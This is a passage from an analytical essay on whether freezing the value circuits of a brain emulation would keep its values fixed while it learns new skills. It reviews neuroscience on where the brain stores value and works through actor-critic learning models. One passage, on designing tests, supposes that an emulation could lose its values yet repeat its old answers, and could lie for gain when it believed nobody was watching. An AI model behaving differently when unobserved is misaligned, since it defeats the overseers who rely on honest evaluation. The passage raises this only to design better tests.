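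The essay in Asterisk is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". It cites a 2023 paper in Nature by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its most specific instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to its own part of the fly's learning centre, much as the theory's many separate predictors would require. Both findings fit the theory, but neither comes close to showing how a person acquires a principle.

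### An addict, a convert and a surgeon

When a man becomes addicted to cocaine and wishes he had not, his endorsed values are unchanged. He still thinks he should stay clean, but the drug's learned value has risen. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so the drug seems far better than his brain had predicted, and his brain increases its prediction. Byrnes observes that people become addicted by using cocaine, not by reading about it.

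If engineers froze the circuits that store a man's learned values before his first dose of an addictive drug, he would probably enjoy the drug without coming to crave it, though some of the bodily changes behind withdrawal might still occur. If they froze the same circuits a year later, after he had become addicted, they would make his craving permanent. Freezing these circuits preserves whatever wants a person has at the time, including those he wishes he didn't have.

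The second case is a woman who loves wine and converts to a religion that forbids alcohol. She still likes the taste as much, and she is as patient and kind as before, but she now believes that drinking is wrong. Only an endorsed value has changed. If she converted because she came to believe new things about God, freezing her value circuits would probably not have prevented the change. She already wanted to do what God asks, and her cortex could still learn new beliefs about what that is.

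One could call her conversion a mere change of belief, because her deepest value, obedience to God, never changed. By that standard, almost any change of principle would count as a change of belief, and the proposal would protect very little that her friends would recognize as her values. If she instead converted because the congregation was warm and welcoming, learned values helped cause the conversion and freezing them might have prevented it, though the two conversions could look identical from outside.

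A medical student feels sick at the sight of an open abdomen, but ten years later she operates calmly. Her innate disgust may be intact, and she has always wanted to heal people, but her brain's prediction of how bad the sight will be has changed. That prediction is a learned value. Byrnes explains exposure therapy for phobias in much the same way. Someone afraid of heights stands on a ladder, terrified, until innate circuits calm the body because nothing has happened. The calm contradicts the prediction of danger, and the synapses that produce the prediction change.

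If those synapses had been frozen, the surgeon might have felt as sick at her thousandth operation as at her first. Her case counts against premise 3, that a person can learn new skills without changing the value circuits, because losing her squeamishness was part of learning to operate. Tenderness towards her patients is a trait, and we can't tell from her steady hands whether it has also lessened.

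### What a test would have to look like

Freezing would have blocked the surgeon's change, which everybody welcomes, and might well have allowed the convert's. So engineers can't infer from unchanged synapses that the values survived. Synapses in the frozen region can't change, because the engineers set the mask to 0 there. If "the values were preserved" means only that those synapses didn't change, no result could show the claim to be false.

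A testable requirement to hold values fixed has to say which values it covers and how much change is too much. Ordinary people's answers change from one month to the next, so zero change is the wrong standard. Engineers could measure how much answers normally change by running 20 copies of the emulation through a normal month, with no mask and no lessons, and giving each the same 200 choices before and after. Suppose these copies change between 8 and 16 answers. An enhanced copy that changes 40 would fail. A copy that changes 12 is within the normal range, but it would still fail if all 12 changes made it more willing to break promises.

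The choices also have to involve giving something up. Byrnes remarks that high-functioning sociopaths can answer quiz questions about honour and justice correctly without being moved by either. An emulation that had stopped caring about honesty would still remember what it used to say about it, and could repeat that in a questionnaire. A better test would give it chances to gain by lying when it believed nobody was watching.

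New knowledge brings decisions that the emulation has never faced, so there is no earlier answer to compare with. For example, an emulation that has learned chemistry may have to decide whether to publish the recipe for a poison. Since value drift depends on what the person would have endorsed before the lessons, the natural judge is the copy that the engineers saved at that point. They could restart it, describe the decision and ask whether it approves. But the saved copy knows no chemistry, so somebody would have to explain the decision to it, and its answer could depend on who did the explaining. The enhanced copy understands the decision best, but its values are the ones in question.

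## Whether values sit in identifiable circuits

Before engineers can freeze the synapses that hold a person's values, they have to find them. Premise 2 assumes that they can. Neuroscientists have looked for value in the brain for decades and found a great deal, but engineers couldn't use most of those findings to decide which synapses to freeze.

### Correlation, necessity and storage

When neuroscientists call a brain region a value region, they may mean that its activity rises and falls with value, that its synapses store the value, or that damaging, silencing or stimulating it changes what an animal chooses. Engineers have a reason to freeze the region only if its synapses store the value.

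The cells in a woman's retinas respond differently to her sister's face than to a stranger's. Destroying her retinas would stop her from recognizing her sister by sight, and stimulating them electrically would make her see flashes. But her memory of her sister's face isn't stored in her retinas, so freezing every synapse there would not preserve it.

A brain region's activity can correlate with learning even when the region isn't needed for it. *Role of the hippocampal CA1 region in incremental value learning* (Jeong, Huh and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the hippocampus, which is best known for its part in remembering facts and events. Hippocampal neurons respond strongly to a signal that something unpleasant is coming, but animals with a damaged hippocampus still learn what the signal predicts in the standard version of the task.

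To demonstrate storage, researchers would have to show that learning changes particular synapses and that undoing the change removes what the animal learned. Nabavi, Malinow and colleagues came close in *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP* (2014). They used light to activate fibres that carry sound signals into the amygdala of rats, and paired the light with electric shocks until the rats feared it. Light pulses in a pattern that weakens synapses then removed the fear, and pulses in a pattern that strengthens them brought it back.

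There is good evidence that identifiable synapses store at least one kind of learned value, a simple fear in rats. But those synapses are at the amygdala's border, so freezing the amygdala might not freeze them. Nobody has done a comparable experiment on a human preference, let alone a principle.

### The case for a value circuit

The broadest support comes from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) pooled 206 such studies with 3,857 participants. It counted one outcome as more valuable than another if participants preferred it, and it excluded results from studies that searched only the brain regions where the experimenters expected an effect.

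Researchers can easily mistake a brain region that responds to excitement for one that responds to value, because winning $10 is both better and more exciting than winning $1. Penalties help to distinguish the two, since losing $10 is exciting but bad. The front of the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, tended to be more active for both larger rewards and larger penalties, so it may track how much is at stake rather than how good the outcome is.

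Bartra's team looked for brain areas that passed five tests. Studies had to report activity there rising with value more consistently than falling with it. They also had to find the rise reliably when people were deciding, when people received the outcome, when the reward was money, and when it was something basic such as juice or music. The two areas that passed were 4.00 cubic centimetres in the lower front of the striatum and 3.59 cubic centimetres in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This cortex is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes and overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex.

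Together they would make up about 0.6 percent of a brain of 1,250 cubic centimetres. If they contained all of a person's values, engineers could freeze them and leave more than 99 percent of the brain free to learn.

That figure depends heavily on the method, though. Bartra's team drew a sphere of 4.12 cubic centimetres around every peak of activity that a study reported, so each patch is about as large as one of these spheres. The tissue carrying the signal could be much smaller or much larger. The studies also agree less than the map suggests. Of the 200 that found activity rising with value somewhere, 145 found it in the striatum and 112 in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Half of the studies had 17 participants or fewer, so some probably missed real effects.

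The patches don't seem to be reserved for value either. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, analysed 466 imaging experiments and found that the value network overlaps considerably with the default mode network, a set of regions more active when people rest than when they work on a task. The overlap includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, add that pooling very different tasks may distort which regions appear in the results.

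Even taken at face value, the map covers what people will pay, drink or look at. It has nothing to do with promises.

Stimulation can show more than imaging because the researcher intervenes. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues passed electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex of three rhesus monkeys while the animals chose between two juices. Coloured squares on a screen showed the type and amount of each juice on offer.

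In the first experiment, the two offers appeared one after the other. A strong current during the first offer made the monkeys favour the second (29 sessions), and a strong current during the second made them favour the first (25 other sessions). The current seems to have disrupted how they valued the offer on the screen. During the second offer, when the monkeys could compare the two, it also made their choices more erratic.

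In the second experiment, the team tried to raise value instead of disrupting it. This was difficult because the neurons for different juices are intermixed, so an electrode can't activate only the ones for grape. To get around this, the team used how these neurons adjust their sensitivity to the range of values on offer.

Suppose apple offers range in value from 0 to 2 and grape offers from 0 to 8, and the neurons for each fruit cover its range with 20 spikes a second. One extra spike a second then raises the encoded value by 0.1 for apple and 0.4 for grape. A weak current that adds one spike a second to every neuron should therefore push the monkey towards grape.

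Over 97 sessions with two monkeys, the current pushed choices towards the juice with the wider range. The correlation was fairly weak (0.34 on the lower of two measures), but it is hard to explain unless these neurons' activity contributes to the choice.

The experiment still doesn't show where the monkey's taste for grape juice is stored. The team shuffled trials with and without current and compared them, so they detected a change in how good the juice seemed during the second or less that the current was on. Whatever makes the monkey like grape was still there on the next trial, and it could be in these neurons' synapses or somewhere upstream.

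Because the neurons are mixed together, engineers who want to protect the value the brain places on honesty, while leaving the value it places on coffee free to change, might have to tell two intermingled sets of synapses apart.

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, who supervised the monkey experiments, suggests in a statement from WashU Medicine that people probably use the same circuit even to decide on a career or a spouse. Experiments on monkeys choosing juice cannot establish this. If he is right, freezing the circuit would affect nearly every choice that depends on preference. But a circuit that compares nursing with accountancy need not store a person's reasons for wanting to be a nurse.

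The evidence that best fits the proposal comes from the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum with a thick head and a thin tail. Kim and Hikosaka recorded from it in monkeys that were learning the values of visual objects. Some values changed often and others stayed the same. *Neurons in the primate caudate nucleus encode reward values of visual objects* reports that neurons in the head followed the changing values and neurons in the tail followed the stable ones. Silencing the head gave the monkeys trouble looking towards the better object only when the values were changing, while silencing the tail did so only when they were stable.

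The head and tail of the caudate also have separate connections. Kim, Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka (2014), in *Separate groups of dopamine neurons innervate caudate head and tail*, found that different dopamine neurons supply them, and that the tail learns slowly but keeps what it learns. In two monkeys, Griggs, Kim and colleagues (2017) traced different inputs to each from the cortex and elsewhere, in *Flexible and Stable Value Coding Areas in Caudate Head and Tail*. A 2026 review, *Brain-inspired strategies for efficient artificial intelligence*, reports that the neurons for long-term object values occupy small areas at the rear of the basal ganglia, while those for flexible values spread more widely towards the front.

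The tail of the caudate nucleus, a compact region with its own dopamine supply, holds the stable values, and the head holds the values that must change with the world. This layout suits an engineer very well, because freezing the tail would leave the head free to learn.

According to *Brain substrates for automatic retrieval of value memory*, a 2021 review, the rear circuits guide automatic eye movements towards objects that used to bring rewards. In a person, they might draw a former smoker's glance to the cigarettes behind a shop counter, a habit he would not mind losing. Unfortunately, these are not the values people are worried about. Silencing the tail also tests only whether it is necessary, so the experiments leave open whether it stores the objects' values or receives them from the cortex.

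In people, the evidence that a brain region is necessary for value-based decisions comes from brain damage. *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex* cites studies in which damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex changed patients' choices in gambling tasks.

The effects were more severe in a patient known as EVR, who had a tumour removed from this part of his brain. His intelligence remained high, but he lost his job, went bankrupt and divorced twice. Saver and Damasio tested him for *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient with acquired sociopathy due to ventromedial frontal damage* (1991), and found that he still reasoned normally about hypothetical social problems and moral dilemmas, though he did not act on that reasoning in his own life.

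People who suffer such damage very early can turn out differently. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Damasio and colleagues, 1999) described two adults who were injured before they were 16 months old. Like people injured later, they behaved badly, but their moral reasoning was also immature.

Three patients are a very small sample, and brain damage is rarely confined to one anatomical region. Still, these cases may mean that people need this region to learn principles and act on them, but not to state principles they have already learned. If so, freezing the region might protect the link between an emulation's principles and its conduct. It would not protect the principles themselves, which must be stored at least partly elsewhere.

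### Value signals across the brain

The localized picture also depends on how researchers analyse their scans. Vickery, Chun and Lee (2011), in *Ubiquity and specificity of reinforcement signals throughout the human brain*, scanned people while they played simple games like rock-paper-scissors against a computer. A conventional analysis, which compares average activity after wins and losses, found differences in a limited set of regions. The team then trained a program to guess whether the player had won or lost from the fine pattern of activity within each region, and it did better than chance almost everywhere in the brain.

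The two methods can disagree because averaging hides differences between neurons. Bartra and colleagues note that roughly equal numbers of neurons seem to fire more and fire less as value rises. If both kinds are mixed in a region, their responses cancel out, and the region's average activity doesn't appear to change with value.

Recordings from single neurons in mice gave a similar result. The International Brain Laboratory's *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) covers 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas, recorded from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The mice had learned to turn a wheel in response to a pattern on a screen, and they received a drink if they turned it the right way. Neurons across much of the brain responded when the drink arrived and the mouse consumed it.

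Neither result shows that learned values are spread throughout the brain. Winning a round or getting a drink also causes surprise and arousal, and a mouse licks when it drinks. The same map showed movement-related activity almost everywhere, so some of the apparent response to reward may come from licking.

Signals of expected value, which are more relevant here, also appear outside Bartra's two patches. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) reports one in the left posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, after separating how pleasant people found a prospect from how strongly they felt about it either way. *Absence of covert face valuation in Autism* (2021) reports that activity in the expected regions tracked how much people liked what they saw, as did activity in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex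 to process signals from the eyes. The activity in the visual cortex may reflect people looking harder at things they like.

Defenders of localization can reasonably reply that signals would also be widespread if a single circuit worked out the value and broadcast it for the rest of the brain to use. To test this reply, researchers have to silence the supposed source.

### What happens when researchers silence it

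In mice, silencing has had the effect the defenders would hope for. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues had mice choose between juices in varying amounts, much as Ballesta's monkeys did. Using light to silence the lateral orbital area, part of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex, severely disrupted the choices.

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, and the rats chose as before. The same group had already silenced the outer part with the same result. The silencing method worked, because it disrupted the same rats on a test of how hard they would work as each reward required more effort than the last. In 2023, *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* still described the results of damaging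 or silencing the orbitofrontal cortex as conflicting. It also listed the medial prefrontal cortex, the thalamus and part of the striatum as places where value signals exist and where similar interventions influence decisions.

Part of the trouble may be that "orbitofrontal cortex" is too coarse a label. In *Dissociable and Paradoxical Roles of Rat Medial and Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Hervig, Fiddian and colleagues (2019) trained rats to touch one of two pictures for a sugar pellet, then swapped which picture was rewarded. Silencing the outer part of the region in 11 rats made them keep choosing the old picture for longer, while silencing the inner part in 14 others made them give it up sooner. In a separate test with new pictures, silencing the outer part made rats learn faster, although it had made them worse at adapting to the swap. A mask that treated the orbitofrontal cortex as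 one region would combine parts that, at least in rats, have opposite effects on how quickly an old choice is abandoned.

Jeong's team reported a more awkward result for the proposal. Earlier recordings in rats had shown value signals in CA1, part of the hippocampus, as strong as those in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex. To test whether CA1 mattered, the team put mice in a T-shaped maze where one arm gave water on 72 percent of visits and the other on 12 percent. The two probabilities swapped without warning about every 40 trials.

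With CA1 silenced, 11 mice took 10.1 trials on average to change their preference after a swap, compared with 8.2 normally. The team fitted the learning rule from the café example to the mice's choices and found that the learning rate had fallen by about 20 percent. The mice relied on their estimates as much as before but updated them more slowly. Silencing three other parts of the hippocampus had no significant effect on learning, nor did silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in another 11 mice.

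The effect was modest, and 11 mice are too few to rule out a small contribution from the orbitofrontal cortex. The task may also have favoured CA1, because the mice were learning the values of places, in which the hippocampus specializes. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex may matter more for the values of objects.

Even so, if the finding holds for people, engineers face a tradeoff. Leaving the hippocampus plastic means it can go on adjusting how much the emulation values various things, but freezing it will probably make it hard for the emulation to remember the chemistry it is taught.

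### Whether the brain stores values at all

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* that brains may not need to assign values to things. The discussion so far has assumed that brains do assign them. Researchers usually infer values from choices, but an animal can choose consistently without working out what each option is worth.

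A simple learner can adjust its habits directly, without estimating how good each option is. Each time turning left brings food, it becomes more likely to turn left. People can also choose by comparing features. Someone looking for a flat might take the cheapest one within half an hour of work without giving any flat an overall score. An economist could still calculate scores that fit that person's choices, and a neuroscientist could find brain activity that correlates with those scores.

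If Hayden and Niv are right, the brain has no store of values to freeze apart from the habits and rules that produce behaviour. Engineers could try to freeze the habits and rules, but learning a skill largely means acquiring new ones.

The monkey experiments are the best reply. The weak current shifted choices towards whichever juice had the wider range of values, as expected if the neurons carried something like a value for each offer. It also made the monkeys respond faster, as they normally do when they value the chosen juice more. So monkeys probably do compute values, at least after long training on choices between two juices. It is much less clear whether people do the same when choosing a flat or a religion.

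On an intermediate view, people do compute values but assemble them when they need them. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024) compares people's initial ratings of items with estimates that the researchers revised as the choices went on. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the revised estimates, and the initial ratings alone did not reliably predict it.

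A man deciding whether to eat a doughnut might remember the last one he had, notice that he is hungry and think of what his doctor told him. The value he assigns to the doughnut depends on memories and beliefs spread over much of his brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may hold the combined result only briefly. Freezing that region might preserve how he combines these inputs while leaving the inputs free to change.

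### Principles and character

There is much less evidence that endorsed values sit in identifiable circuits than there is for the learned values of things like doughnuts and juice. Some of the evidence on endorsed values points to different parts of the brain.

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) looked for values that people refuse to sell. They scanned 32 adults who read pairs of opposing statements and chose the ones they agreed with. Some pairs were about trivial things, such as drinking tea, and others were about matters like abortion. Participants could then earn up to $100 per statement by signing a document that said the opposite of what they had chosen. The researchers treated a statement as sacred if the participant would not sell it.

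Sacred statements had produced more activity in two regions on the left side of the brain. One was the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, which other studies have linked to judgments of right and wrong. The other was the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the side of the frontal lobe, which helps people retrieve rules and the meanings of words. Berns and colleagues concluded that people handle sacred values by looking up rules rather than by weighing pros and cons.

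If they are right, a mask over Bartra's two regions would not cover the values people hold most firmly. Engineers could extend the mask to the region that retrieves the meanings of words, but an emulation learning Mandarin probably needs to change that region.

This is correlation again. A statement about abortion also differs from one about tea in many ways besides being sacred, including how much people have argued about it. And refusing $100 is fairly weak evidence that someone would refuse any amount.

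Dementia provides evidence about character. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives of patients with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal and temporal lobes and often changes behavior before memory. Alzheimer's disease typically damages memory first. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly destroys the neurons that control movement.

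Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel that the patient had become a different person. Changes in moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, best predicted that feeling. Memory loss had no measurable effect once the researchers controlled for the other symptoms. This supports the idea that an emulation's friends would care more about its kindness than about its memories.

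The survey also suggests that moral character depends more on some parts of the brain than on others, because the three diseases did not affect it equally. But the survey relied on relatives' impressions rather than brain scans, and the frontal and temporal lobes together make up more than half of the human cortex. Freezing that much of an emulation would protect much of the person's character, but it would also severely impair the emulation's ability to learn.

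Attempts to link personality to the structure of healthy brains have mostly failed. Avinun, Israel and colleagues (2020) scanned 1,107 university students and compared the results with five broad traits, including agreeableness and conscientiousness (*Little evidence for associations between the Big Five personality traits and variability in brain gray or white matter*). They found one weak association, between conscientiousness and the surface area of part of the temporal lobe, and advised caution because earlier studies had not found it.

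Many small studies had linked differences in brain structure and function to cognitive ability and mental health, but their findings often contradicted one another. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) offer a likely reason in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*. Using data from about 50,000 people, they found that these links are usually so weak that small samples mostly pick up noise.

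None of this rules out a circuit for kindness. A scanner that measures the thickness of the cortex can't detect the strengths of its synapses, so two brains could look identical in a scan and still store different things. Researchers could read those strengths in an emulation and run the storage test that they can't run on living people. They would weaken some synapses in a copy of the person, see whether the copy became less kind, and then restore them. Finding the circuit this way might require making many copies cruel.

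## Whether skills can be learned without changing value circuits

According to Premise 3, an emulation could still learn new skills if engineers found and froze the circuits that hold the person's values. The surgeon who had to lose her squeamishness was an exception, but she could be a special case. In the standard account of learning by trial and error, however, the brain uses its estimate of value to correct its actions, so freezing that estimate would interfere with many kinds of learning.

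### Actor and critic

Computer scientists often divide a trial-and-error learner into two parts. The actor chooses what to do, and the critic estimates how much reward the learner can expect from its current situation. In a chess player, the actor picks the move and the critic judges how good the position is.

Both parts learn from the reward prediction error, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation before the action, s′ is the situation after it, r is any reward that arrives in between, and V is the critic's estimate. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The café rule was a simple case of this, with no next situation to consider. After each step the learner adjusts both parts:

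V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

p(s, a) ← p(s, a) + βδ

p(s, a) is the actor's tendency to take action a in situation s, α is the critic's learning rate, and β is the actor's.

Suppose a player's critic values her position at 0.5, and her next move leads to a position it values at 0.8. With γ at 1, δ is 0.3, although she hasn't won anything yet. She becomes more likely to play that move again, and the critic's estimate of the earlier position rises. A good critic can provide feedback on every move this way, whereas the result of the game provides only one number for perhaps forty moves.

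Many neuroscientists think that, roughly, dopamine in the basal ganglia carries δ, the lower part of the striatum acts as the critic, and the upper part acts as the actor. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a review, presents evidence that dopamine trains the striatum in this way.

The mapping is approximate. *Striatal and Tegmental Neurons Code Critical Signals for Temporal-Difference Learning*, a study of chicks, describes both dopamine neurons and striatal neurons as part of the critic, and the habenula synapses that Li studied in mice also seem to help compute δ. But the best candidate for a critic is the nucleus accumbens, which makes up much of the lower striatum. The review *Striatal Circuits as a Common Node for Autism Pathophysiology* (Fuccillo, 2016) links it to motivation and reward in rodents, and Bartra's striatal patch lies in the same lower region in people. Engineers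 who wanted to freeze learned values would almost certainly include the nucleus accumbens.

### A critic that cannot learn

Suppose a task has two steps. In situation A, the right action leads to situation B. In B, the right action brings a reward of 1 and ends the trial. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the engineers froze the critic before it had learned anything about the task, so its value estimates V(A) and V(B) stay at 0.

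When the learner acts correctly at B, δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1. When it acts correctly at A, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The learner therefore learns to act correctly at B but never learns how to get there from A.

Eligibility traces, the fading records at synapses, partly solve the problem by letting the signal at B reach the action at A. The trace shrinks by a factor of γλ at each step, where λ (lambda) sets how long it lasts. If γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the action at A receives 0.45 of the signal from B.

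The table compares a frozen critic with one that learns at a rate of α = 0.4 without traces. It assumes the learner happens to act correctly every time.

| Trial | Frozen critic: signal for A's action | Same, with trace | Frozen critic: signal for B's action | Learning critic: signal for A's action | Learning critic: signal for B's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
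| 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

As the critic learns a higher value for B, reaching B produces a positive prediction error (δ), which reinforces the action at A. The errors at both steps then shrink as the critic's predictions improve. With a frozen critic, the action at B is reinforced as strongly on the thousandth trial as on the first. This would be worse in an emulation with raised plasticity, because the shrinking of δ helps stop synaptic change once the learner has mastered a task.

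A frozen critic also makes it hard to unlearn an action. If the reward at B stops, a critic that had learned to expect 1 produces a δ of −1, which weakens the action. A critic frozen at 0 produces a δ of 0, so the learner keeps taking an action that is no longer rewarded.

Traces become less useful as tasks get longer. An action taken ten steps before the reward receives 0.45 to the tenth power, or about one three-thousandth, of the signal. Raising λ to 1 increases this share to 0.35, but the learner then credits nearly everything it did on the way and needs many more trials to tell which actions mattered. A frozen critic can therefore make trial-and-error learning very slow, though not impossible, which is a serious drawback when the goal is to speed up learning.

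An adult's critic has learned many useful values, which favours the proposal. An emulation starting Mandarin already likes being understood and getting exercises right, so many of the steps towards fluency have sensible values from the start. Problems arise where the frozen values are missing or wrong. A beginner at chess places no value on a pawn with a clear path to the far end of the board, and with a frozen critic he never would.

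Suppose the medical student's critic wrongly assigns the operating theatre a value of −1, and the corridor outside has a value of 0. When she walks in, the prediction error is δ = 0 + 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9, which trains her actor to stay out. If her critic is frozen, the same error recurs every time she walks in.

### What mice cannot learn without striatal plasticity

This is a model, and real brains might avoid the problem. The most direct evidence comes from mice that lack NMDA receptors in the striatum. Many synapses need these receptors to strengthen or weaken, so removing them is a crude biological version of setting the mask to 0.

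In *Disrupted motor learning and long-term synaptic plasticity in mice lacking NMDAR1* (2006), Dang, Yokoi and colleagues deleted an essential part of the NMDA receptor in the striatum alone. The neurons changed shape only slightly, but the mice were severely impaired at learning movements.

In *Severely Impaired Learning and Altered Neuronal Morphology in Mice Lacking NMDA Receptors* (2011), Beutler, Eldred and colleagues removed the receptors from the striatum's main type of neuron and tested the mice on three learning tasks. On the rotarod, a rod that turns faster and faster until the mouse falls off, 12 control mice got much better at staying on over nine trials in three days, while 11 altered mice did not improve. After a week of daily sessions, the altered mice had not learned to press a lever for food, and after 400 trials they had not learned to leave a compartment when a tone warned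 of a shock. Yet they moved around their cages as much as other mice and gripped just as well.

The altered mice had other problems that might partly explain this. They started out worse on the rotarod, their striatal neurons were smaller with shorter branches, and they may have lacked the receptors while their brains were still developing. Beutler and colleagues also note that a similar strain could still learn to press a lever, though poorly. But poor coordination at the start can't fully explain why the mice failed to improve. *A Novel Form of Memory for Auditory Fear Conditioning* reports that mice that had lost about 90 percent of their striatal neurons matched controls in their first rotarod session but never improved.

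Balancing on a rod differs greatly from organic chemistry, so a more abstract task is more informative. In *Corticostriatal plasticity is necessary for learning intentional neuroprosthetic skills*, Koralek, Jin and colleagues (2012) connected neurons in the motor cortex of rodents to a computer that turned their activity into a tone. To earn a reward, the animals had to bring the pitch to one of two targets, which they could do without moving. When the researchers made the reward less attractive or broke its link with the tone, the animals' responses showed that they were pursuing a goal rather than acting from habit. Deleting NMDA receptors in the striatum disrupted learning of the task.

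The same group then tried neurons in the visual cortex. In *Cortico-Striatal Circuits are a Key Component of Learning in brain-machine interface tasks*, Neely, Koralek and colleagues (2018) report that mice could not learn to control the tone while light silenced the inner part of their upper striatum. The mice learned on later days, when the team left the light off. Mice that had already mastered the task performed normally when the same region was silenced.

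That last result is encouraging for the milder scheme of freezing the region after the lessons, but less so for freezing it during them. Silencing is harsher than a mask, though, because it stops neurons from firing as well as learning. Koralek's experiment is closer to freezing and supports the same conclusion.

Freezing the striatum overnight could also impair skill learning, even if engineers left it plastic during lessons. *Coupling between motor cortex and striatum increases during sleep* reports that rats learning a skill need working NMDA receptors in the striatum between practice sessions as well as during them, so part of the learning seems to happen after the lesson ends.

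Increasing plasticity fits the same pattern. *Striatal GluN2B involved in motor skill learning and stimulus-response learning* reports that mice engineered to make more of one component of the NMDA receptor throughout the forebrain learn movements better and show more strengthening at synapses from the cortex to the striatum. The striatum is therefore one of the places where engineers seeking faster skill learning would most want the mask to increase plasticity.

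### Whether freezing only the critic would help

A defender of the proposal could accept all of this and freeze only the critic. The upper striatum, where the actor is supposed to be, would remain plastic.

Experiments on mice without NMDA receptors don't show whether this would work. Dang and colleagues found that deleting the receptors disrupted the strengthening of synapses in the upper striatum and the weakening of synapses in the lower striatum, so their mice had both a damaged actor and a damaged critic. Neely's team silenced only part of the upper striatum, so their results are weak evidence about whether the critic has to learn.

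Mutations in the gene neuroligin-3 are associated with autism in people. In *Autism-associated neuroligin-3 mutations commonly impair striatal circuits to boost repetitive behaviors*, Rothwell, Fuccillo and colleagues (2014) found that mice with such mutations learned the rotarod better than normal mice. The cause was in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum, where the mutations weakened inhibition onto one type of neuron. This was surprising because one would expect the cause to be in the cerebellum or the upper striatum, which help to control movement.

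According to Fuccillo's review, deleting the gene from only those neurons in the mature accumbens was enough to produce the improvement. The team also used a virus to make accumbens neurons less excitable, which improved or worsened rotarod learning depending on which of two neuron types they targeted.

A region that most researchers associate with motivation therefore affects how well mice learn to balance. But the experiment changed how readily the neurons fired, and an accumbens with frozen synapses would still fire. Blocking plasticity in the accumbens without changing its activity would have given stronger evidence against the proposal. Engineers can't treat the accumbens as irrelevant to movement, but the experiment doesn't show that its synapses have to change for a mouse to learn a movement.

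Rothwell's study also gives a reason to be careful about making a learner faster. The mutant mice improved because they settled sooner into a fixed pattern of steps on the rod, which his team interpreted as a form of repetitive behaviour. A change that looks like quicker learning on one task may be a stronger tendency to repeat the same actions.

### Learning from errors that are not about reward

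Some learning does not need a critic. The clearest case is adjusting the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves, as Nguyen-Vu's mice had to do. If the eyes move too slowly, the image slides across the retina, and the brain can use that slide as the error signal.

Let g be the speed of the eyes divided by the speed of the head. A man puts on new glasses that magnify by 10 percent, so g needs to rise from 1.0 to 1.1. A simple rule for the adjustment is:

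g ← g + η(1.1 − g)

With η at 0.2, g goes to 1.02, then 1.036, and so on towards 1.1. This rule uses neither r nor V. The error also gives the direction and size of the correction, whereas δ only indicates that things went better or worse than expected, so the learner has to find the correction by experiment.

Much of this learning happens in the cerebellum. In mice, *NMDARs in granule cells contribute to parallel fiber–Purkinje cell synaptic plasticity* reports that removing NMDA receptors from one type of cerebellar neuron impaired adjustment of the eye reflex, while removing them from another type did not. Neither change had much effect on ordinary movement. Blocking both the strengthening and the weakening of certain cerebellar synapses reduced the learning but did not abolish it, so the learning happens in more than one place. None of those places needs to be in a value circuit, so premise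 3 is probably true for skills of this kind.

Perceptual learning, such as getting better at hearing small differences in pitch, looks like another good candidate because much of it happens in sensory cortex. But in the gerbil experiments it also involved the orbitofrontal cortex and the rear of the striatum. The review *How may the basal ganglia contribute to auditory categorization and speech perception?* raises the possibility that learning the sounds of a language also depends on reward signals in the striatum.

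Even learning that one event follows another, with no reward involved, may engage the critic's brain regions. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats learning that one neutral cue predicts another, before either cue was linked to reward. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and in part of the upper striatum tracked errors in these predictions, as it later tracked errors in predicting reward.

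This is a correlation, so the rats might have learned the sequence just as well without the dopamine. If they did need it, engineers who froze the accumbens to protect what a person wants could also impair her ability to learn things that don't matter to her.

### A dopamine signal that teaches without value

The most promising finding for the proposal is a dopamine signal that trains actions regardless of how well they turn out. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) describes this signal in mice that heard a burst of tones and went to a left or right port depending on whether the tones were mostly high or mostly low.

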